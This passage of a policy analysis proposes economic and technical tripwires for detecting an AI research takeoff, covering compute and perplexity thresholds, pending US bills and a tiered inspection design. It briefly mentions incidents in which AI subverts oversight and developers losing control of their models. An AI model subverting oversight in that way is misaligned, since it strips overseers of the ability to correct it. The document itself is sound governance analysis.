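| Rent for a fixed type of chip | Days | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Long-term real interest rates | Seconds, once investors know | Only if the news gets out | Possible | Unclear |
| Stock of AI chips | Weeks after each quarter | None | Fairly strong, late | Weak |
| Labour hours per new factory | Months to years | None | Strong | Weak |
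| Electricity generation | About two months | None | Strong | Weak |
| Jobs and total pay | About a week after each month | None | Misleading, as hiring may rise | Strong |
| Price of a fixed basket of jobs | About a month | Weak | Misleading, as goods may cost more | Fairly strong |
| Capital share of income | Two to three months after each quarter | None | Weak, as shortages raise profits | Strong, slow |
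| Real GDP | One month after each quarter | None | Late | Weak |

No indicator does well in all three columns. A government would do better with a separate tripwire for each transformation than with one index averaged from the whole table, because averaging would hide an extreme reading for automated research among ten ordinary ones.

### Two out of three

Each of these tripwires could use several indicators. Suppose there are three, each of which detects 80% of the takeoffs it is meant for and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If their errors are independent and the starting probability is 5%, different rules give these results:

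| Rule | False alarms | Takeoffs detected | Probability that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 5% | 80% | 46% |
| Any one of three | 14% | 99% | 27% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 90% | 87% |
| All three | 0.01% | 51% | 99.5% |

Requiring two of three indicators produces fewer false alarms and misses fewer takeoffs than relying on a single indicator. Requiring all three makes false alarms almost impossible but misses half of the takeoffs.

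The advantage shrinks if the indicators share a cause. Suppose an investment boom pushes all three past their thresholds in 3% of years, and their other errors are independent. Each indicator alone still has a 5% false-alarm rate, but the rate for two of three rises from 0.7% to about 3%, and the probability that an alarm is real falls from 87% to 60%. The vacancy rule had this weakness in 2024, when the same unusual labour market affected both unemployment and vacancies.

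A tripwire that combines indicators should use ones that give false alarms for different reasons. Chip sales, fab spending and electricity connections all rise when investors are optimistic, so agreement among them adds little evidence. A tripwire for an industrial takeoff could combine electricity generation, labour hours per new factory and the number of robots installed. A boom would raise electricity generation and robot installations, but it would not normally let builders put up the same factory with half the labour. The rule could require a fall in labour hours and a rise in at least one of the other two.

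Several indicators can also miss a takeoff for the same reason. If the three indicators were electricity, payrolls and chip sales, a secret software explosion would cross none of the thresholds, and the true detection rate would be close to zero instead of 90%.

### Goodhart's law

The calculations so far assume that nobody changes their behaviour because of the tripwire. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target.

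The simplest problem with a threshold is that companies can evade it. If a rule covers data centres above one gigawatt, a developer can build two of 0.6 gigawatts on neighbouring plots. If a rule takes effect when AI completes 90% of research tasks without help, a company can have a person approve each result, which lowers the official share without slowing the work. Companies may also have reasons to exaggerate. One trying to attract investors might want to be the first to announce that AI has doubled its speed.

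A tripwire based on market prices can fail even if nobody manipulates them. Suppose a government announces that it will halt large training runs once the ten-year real interest rate reaches 5%. Investors who would otherwise have expected explosive growth now expect the government to prevent it. They have less reason to demand high interest rates, so the announcement itself may keep the rate below 5% and deprive the government of its signal. Officials could avoid this by using high rates to prompt an investigation rather than a specific restriction.

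Regulators can look for evasion by checking whether reports cluster just below a threshold. If forty data centres report between 0.9 and 1.0 gigawatts and only three report between 1.0 and 1.1, a 1-gigawatt threshold is probably affecting what companies build or declare. Graduated requirements would weaken the incentive, since a company would gain little by staying just below any one level. A second measure of the same activity can also help detect evasion. If a company's reported share of automated research stayed at 89% for a year while the compute it needed for a fixed test score fell much faster than before, an auditor would have reason to check the reported share.

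Finally, a tripwire that works may look like a false alarm. If an alarm leads to a pause and nothing dramatic follows, critics can say there was never any danger, and officials may raise the threshold. Officials cannot settle that argument with the indicator alone. They would have a better chance if, before responding, they published a forecast of how each indicator would move without a response, then compared the forecast with what happened at developers or in countries that had not paused.

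## Attaching policy to a threshold

Legislators have tied spending and regulation to measured quantities for decades. Some of those laws stopped working in the conditions they were meant for, and an AI tripwire could fail in the same way.

### Benefits that ended while unemployment stayed high

In most US states, regular unemployment benefits last up to 26 weeks. Under a law from 1970, a state with high unemployment automatically adds up to 13 weeks, or 20 in the worst cases. One of the formulas that states can use starts the extra payments when two conditions hold:

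1. The state's unemployment rate, averaged over three months, is at least 6.5%.
2. That average is at least 110% of the average for the same months in either of the previous two years.

To prevent frequent switching, payments must continue for at least 13 weeks once they start and stay off for at least 13 weeks once they stop. The 110% look-back condition compares unemployment with its level in earlier years, so a state where unemployment is always high doesn't qualify every year. In a long slump, however, the condition can end payments while unemployment is still high, because the earlier years used for comparison were high too.

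| Year | Unemployment | Lower rate of the previous two years | Ratio | Extra payments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 100% | No |
| 2 | 9% | 5% | 180% | Yes |
| 3 | 10% | 5% | 200% | Yes |
| 4 | 10% | 9% | 111% | Yes |
| 5 | 10% | 10% | 100% | No |

In year 5 unemployment is still twice its level before the slump, but payments stop because unemployment is no longer rising. This happened after the 2008 financial crisis. In December 2010 Congress let states compare current unemployment with the previous three years instead of two, which only postponed the problem. California's extended benefits ended in May 2012, when unemployment there was still near 11%, and by the end of that year no state was paying them.

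A tripwire for AI research would fail in the same way if it compared each year's progress with the year before. Suppose algorithms became three times as efficient each year through 2026 and nine times as efficient each year after that. The comparison would show the pace doubling in 2027 and no change in 2028, although research would still be running at twice its old speed. The tripwire therefore needs a fixed baseline period, such as 2024.

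Leaving each decision to legislators also causes problems. Congress created a separate emergency benefit in 2008 that it had to keep renewing. In the summer of 2010 it let the programme lapse for about seven weeks while senators argued about the cost, even though national unemployment was above 9%.

A threshold can also trigger as designed without changing policy. Under a 2003 law, the trustees of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, must issue a warning when they expect general taxes to cover more than 45% of its costs within seven years. The president must then propose a remedy, but Congress doesn't have to adopt it. George W. Bush proposed one in 2008, which Congress did not pass, and later warnings have not led to a remedy either.

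### Counting training operations

The best-known numerical triggers for AI count the operations used to train a model.

| Law | Threshold | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, and all developers must report critical incidents, usually within 15 days |
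| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Similar duties for large developers, with 72 hours to report an incident |

A model that crosses the European threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can argue that it does not. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold without new legislation. In California, a state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027.

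The 10²⁶ threshold first appeared in an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, when no known model had reached it. The order required developers to tell the federal government about any model that reached the threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the federal trigger lasted less than fifteen months.

Large developers now routinely train models of that size. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, a site with a million H100-equivalents, such as OpenAI's in Abilene, would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in seven hours and 10²⁶ in about three days. The thresholds still identify which companies are big enough to regulate, but crossing one no longer serves as a warning.

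Algorithmic progress also weakens compute thresholds, by letting capable models stay under them. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two thirds a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take less than 10²⁵ in just over two years. The tenfold gap between the Californian and European thresholds therefore equals about two years of algorithmic progress at the normal pace, or about six months at four times that pace.

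Internal use is another gap, because many of the duties begin when a developer releases a model. A software intelligence explosion would depend on models that a company keeps for its own research. Running thousands of copies of a model as researchers does not increase the compute used to train it. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use but does not specify which measurements to include.

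### Perplexity as a shared limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a yardstick that reflects better algorithms as well as more chips. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It is usually easier to work with its logarithm, also called pretraining loss:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

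A lower log-perplexity means better predictions. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at about 0.68 to 0.70, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). With natural logarithms, this is equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about 50% every time. Developers would agree on a limit and not go below it until they had reached a milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's chain of reasoning.

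OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea a week later. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or explain what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal therefore has an indicator and the outline of a response, but no threshold yet.

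Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied by publishing the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it as a limit. He argues that loss does not capture much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that capping it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems.

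OpenAI's models support the first objection. Lorica reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A perplexity tripwire would have registered almost nothing while OpenAI developed its reasoning models.

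In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much a cap would leave uncontrolled. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. On this estimate, a cap could cut the speed of progress by about half at most. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models, and the slowdown would probably be smaller if a cap led companies to move researchers and chips into reinforcement learning.

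Comparing companies is harder than tracking one, because each divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 910. One company splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and gets an average loss per token of 0.70, while the other uses 1,800 tokens and gets 0.51. A limit of 0.60 would stop only the second company. Davidmanheim warns that this would happen to Anthropic, which uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove that bias, and a third party could supply the same secret text to every company.

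Deliberate gaming would take more work to prevent. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it would comply with any perplexity limit. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would need to read the training code and data to catch subtler ones.

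Larsen and colleagues also worry about an overhang, meaning progress that researchers have made but developers have not yet used. If researchers kept finding better algorithms under a cap, a company that broke the agreement could quickly catch up to where it would have been without the cap. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party enforces it, because even a temporary delay provides more time and a first standard could be improved later.

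Perplexity seems more useful as a reporting requirement than as the only limit on what companies build. A sudden fall in one company's figures would reveal better pretraining, but progress could continue even if the figures stayed stable.

### What Congress is considering

In early December 2026, Congress was discussing three bills to regulate the most advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

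| Bill | Distinctive powers |
|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and the government can limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | The least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act's power to limit capability growth comes closest to a response to a software intelligence explosion. But most of the bill's measures would not start for 18 months. Under Chan and colleagues' central estimates, AI progress would already be ten times faster 17 months after full automation, so the law would have to be in place well before then.

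The bill would also allow the government to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That test is sensible for a model about to help with an attack, but much less suited to accelerating research, where the government may need to act before any single model looks immediately dangerous.

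Even quick legislation is slow by comparison. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors took seven weeks to turn a discussion draft into a bill, which *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress. They introduced the bill on 23 July, and it was still not law more than four months later.

That earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have required companies to disclose mass layoffs related to AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. These disclosures could help officials judge whether AI was causing a fall in employment, although a company can often choose what to blame for its layoffs. The draft would also have banned state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years, which could have suspended the California and New York thresholds. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal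 framework yet proposed but thought this ban made it harmful overall.

A bill can contain a numerical threshold without creating a tripwire. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a draft, circulated by Anthropic, under which the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk. Nobody can measure damage that hasn't happened, so the decision to block a model would depend on whose forecast the government accepted. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now.

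A regulator also needs enough staff to use its powers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a proposed pre-release check would bind companies only as far as CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could keep up with new models.

### Reporting on automated research

A check before release would not cover models that companies use only for their own research. Advocacy groups raised this in a September letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They asked for mandatory, independent evaluations before companies deploy models internally and before they release them.

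Chan and colleagues make a similar proposal and add standard reports on how far AI has automated research. Companies would disclose how they divide spending among people, experiments and running AI, how they decide to give AI a larger internal role, and any incidents involving internal systems. Auditors might also work permanently inside some companies, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors do at nuclear power plants.

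If reports showed a dangerous acceleration, the government could require better monitoring, limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period, or have data centres pause particular research workloads. Pausing particular workloads could slow automated research without shutting down the services that customers use, but only if the data centre's operator could tell the two apart. Cloud companies often know little about what their customers are running, for privacy reasons.

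Some of this reporting has begun voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much research AI does, how well people oversee its agents and how the company allocates compute. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

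### Who decides once the threshold is crossed

A law can give officials more or less control over what happens after an alarm. An automatic trigger, like the one for extended unemployment benefits, starts the response without another decision. A discretionary trigger, like the emergency power in the SAFE AI Act, allows officials to respond but does not require them to. A presumptive trigger falls between the two, with the response taking effect unless officials object by a deadline.

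The case for automatic triggers is strongest where delay does serious harm. A company about to lose billions of dollars will lobby hard against a restriction, and officials who know that the alarm might be false will be tempted to wait for one more report. An automatic rule also gives officials less opportunity to favour a particular company. However, nobody can correct an obvious mistake. When the Sahm rule gave a false recession alarm in 2024, the economist who invented it could explain why she doubted the signal, but a law that tied emergency cheques to the rule would have sent them out anyway.

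Discretion lets officials consider evidence that the formula leaves out, which matters for an event that has never happened. But discretion also makes abuse easier. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power could let a government slow research at every company except one it favoured. A president could also threaten to restrict a company unless it helped with surveillance, or ignore an alarm at a company run by an ally.

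Presumptive triggers reduce both problems without removing them. The United States has used one to close military bases. An independent commission drew up a list, and once the president had approved it, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution against the whole list. Members of Congress normally fight to save bases in their own districts, but they never blocked a list in the four rounds that used this procedure, from 1991 to 2005. They could not remove individual bases from the list, so it was hard for any member to protect only their own.

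An AI rule could copy that feature. If a response applied to every developer above the threshold, an official who objected would have to lift it for all of them and publish the reasons. Companies could still appeal to a court, but the restriction would normally stay in force during the appeal. Applying the response to every developer would not help much if only one company had crossed the threshold, because an objection would then benefit that company alone.

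The right type of trigger depends mostly on how much harm a false alarm would do. Disclosure requirements can be automatic because imposing them by mistake does little harm. Income support can be automatic too, since people who lose their jobs need money whether or not AI is responsible. Limits on AI development are harmful if imposed by mistake but may be useless if they come late, so a presumptive trigger suits them best.

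### A design in three tiers

The table shows how these choices might fit together. The third tier has two responses, one for automated research and one for mass unemployment.

| | Tier 1: disclosure | Tier 2: inspection | Tier 3: limits on scaling | Tier 3: income support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Compute a company uses to develop AI | (a) Share of research work AI completes with only high-level supervision; (b) compute needed for a fixed score on a secret test; (c) share of the research budget spent on running AI | Indicators (a) and (b), checked by inspectors | Employment rate of people aged 25 to 54 |
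| Data holder | Developer and its cloud providers | Developer | Developer, with inspectors able to see the original records | National statistical office |
| Threshold | 100,000 H100-equivalents | Any two of: (a) at 25%; (b) down 40% in three months; (c) at 25% | (a) at 50% and (b) down 40% in three months | 3 points below the 2025 average |
| Persistence | One quarter | Two monthly reports in a row | One inspection lasting up to a month | Three-month average |
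| Response | Confidential monthly reports | Inspectors arrive within two weeks | No increase in compute for automated research and no larger training runs, starting after two weeks unless officials object | Longer unemployment benefits |
| Exit | Below 80,000 for a year | Two inspections, six months apart, find fewer than two thresholds crossed | Safeguards pass an independent test, or 180 days go by without a renewal based on new evidence | Within 1.5 points of the 2025 average for a year |
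| Review of the rule | Every January | Every six months | Every six months, and after each use | Every two years |

These thresholds are only rough starting points. Tier 1 would cover all five leading developers whose compute Epoch AI has estimated, since even the smallest was using about six times the threshold at the end of 2025. The Tier 1 threshold should not rise automatically as chips improve, because better algorithms are also making each chip more useful.

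The compute needed for a fixed score falls by about 24% in three months if the historical rate of two thirds a year still holds. A fall of 40% in the same period means algorithms are improving almost twice as fast. The comparison is always with the historical rate, so a year of rapid progress would not make another equally rapid year look normal.

Anthropic has already passed one of the Tier 2 thresholds, with AI completing 26% of its research and development in August 2026. Crossing either of the others for two months would bring in inspectors. This seems about right for a company whose progress METR thinks has roughly doubled in speed.

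An early inspection also saves time later. Suppose progress jumps to twice its old speed at a company that nobody has inspected. It takes three months to collect the data, one more for a second report, two weeks for inspectors to arrive, a month for the inspection and two weeks for objections, so the limits start after six months. On Chan and colleagues' central estimates, progress would reach ten times its old speed about a month and a half later. If inspectors were already on site, they could check the data as it came in, and the limits could start after three and a half months, about four months before progress reached that speed.

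But if the explosion went twice as fast as those estimates, progress would reach tenfold speed in 3.8 months. Even with inspectors in place, the limits would take effect only about a week before then. In that case the regulator would need its discretionary emergency power, and it should practise using it.

### Matching costs to reliability

Twenty inspectors at $300,000 each would cost $6 million a year. A needless limit on scaling would cost far more. Anthropic alone spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, so a restriction that left a fifth of that idle would waste about $2 billion in three months, not counting delays to medicines and other benefits of the research. An uncertain alarm is enough to justify inspection, which is cheap, but limits should wait until inspectors have ruled out a reporting error or a one-off improvement.

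The drawbacks of a limit also depend on how the government words it. Holding compute for automated research at its current level would let customers keep using existing models and people continue their own experiments. It would also allow better algorithms to pile up unused, creating the overhang that Larsen and colleagues describe. When the limit ends, the regulator should therefore let compute rise in steps and check the company's safeguards after each one.

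An ordinary recession is the most likely cause of a false alarm for income support. A fall of three points in the employment rate of 25- to 54-year-olds would have triggered payments after 2008 and again in 2020. Those payments would have been useful, because many people had lost their jobs. Since the threshold uses a fixed baseline instead of a look-back rule, payments would have continued through the long recovery after the financial crisis.

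A basic income for everyone needs a stricter trigger. Each $100 a month for about 270 million American adults would cost roughly $320 billion a year. Payments could begin when the employment rate, averaged over six months, was eight percentage points below its 2025 level, and increase as the rate fell further. Even the 2020 collapse in employment was too brief to meet that test. These payments would probably start earlier than ones tied to a capital share of 80%, and the trigger would rely on monthly jobs data instead of the national accounts.

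### Supplying and checking the data

Developers would have to supply most of the research data, but other companies could confirm parts of it. Cloud providers know how many chips each customer rents, and electricity meters show whether a supposedly idle building is in use. Neither source shows how much research AI systems have done, so inspectors would need access to the developers' own records.

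The regulator could start with a random sample of completed tasks and check how much people had contributed to each. If AI's true share were around 25%, a sample of 2,000 tasks would estimate it to within about two percentage points, 95% of the time. Deciding what counts as a task is harder. A company could lower AI's measured share by splitting AI's work into fewer, larger tasks and people's work into many small ones. The regulator should fix the definition in advance and weight tasks by how long they would have taken a person before AI.

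Inspectors could check how much compute a fixed score requires by choosing a small training run and having the company repeat it while they watched. This would not reveal a method the company had hidden. Employees might reveal it if the law protected those who exposed false figures and imposed large penalties on executives who signed such figures.

In their paper on measurement, Chan and colleagues suggest four kinds of data for confidential reporting to governments: the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI subverted oversight, the division of compute, and the capital share of research spending. Publishing only an industry average could hide an outlier. If AI did 20% of the research at four companies and 90% at a fifth, the average would be 34%. Publishing the highest result as a broad band, such as 75% to 100%, without naming the company would be better.

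Confidentiality carries a political risk as well. Officials who saw all the reports would know which company was closest to extremely capable AI, and might try to take control of it or keep the news from everyone else. The law could reduce that risk by requiring that the same reports go to a legislative committee with members from more than one party and to an independent auditor. More people could then leak them, but that seems better than letting one office decide what the rest of the government may know.

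Private auditors could expand quickly if companies paid them, but an auditor who depends on a developer for work has a reason not to upset it. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that with only about five frontier developers, government assessments might be faster and more independent. A small public inspectorate that hired outside specialists as needed would fit an industry of that size.

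### When a rival country does not take part

Disclosure, inspection and income support would work in one country whatever other countries did. Limits on scaling are harder to defend if a rival keeps going. Suppose a country's developers are six months ahead, and a limit halves their speed for six months. They make three months' worth of progress while the rival makes six, so their lead shrinks to three months. A second limit of the same length would eliminate it. The lead could shrink faster if the rival stole algorithms that the developers had accumulated but not used.

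Whether foreign competition is a reason to avoid limits depends on the danger. If the main fear is that a rival will gain a military advantage, slowing down alone could make things worse. If a company is about to lose control of its own systems, a rival's refusal to slow down does nothing to make those systems safer. The law should therefore let officials object to a limit because of foreign competition, but not if inspectors have found that the developer cannot control its models. The objection should rest on an intelligence assessment, because developers have a reason to exaggerate how close their rivals are.

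Foreign progress is also hard to measure. Satellites can find data centres and customs records can help track chips, but neither shows how much of a rival's research is done by AI. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing tools to verify agreements before anyone signs one, and establishing norms for sharing incidents and early-warning indicators. They also suggest that countries clarify whether and how they would deter a rival from scaling up automated research. They cite *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, among other work on verification and deterrence.

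An agreement could begin by requiring only that each country report when one of its developers crosses an agreed threshold, without revealing how. A government could conceal a crossing, so the reports would deserve only limited trust at first. The countries could add limits later if inspectors from both sides gained access to the largest data centres. Each country could suspend its own limits if the other refused an inspection.
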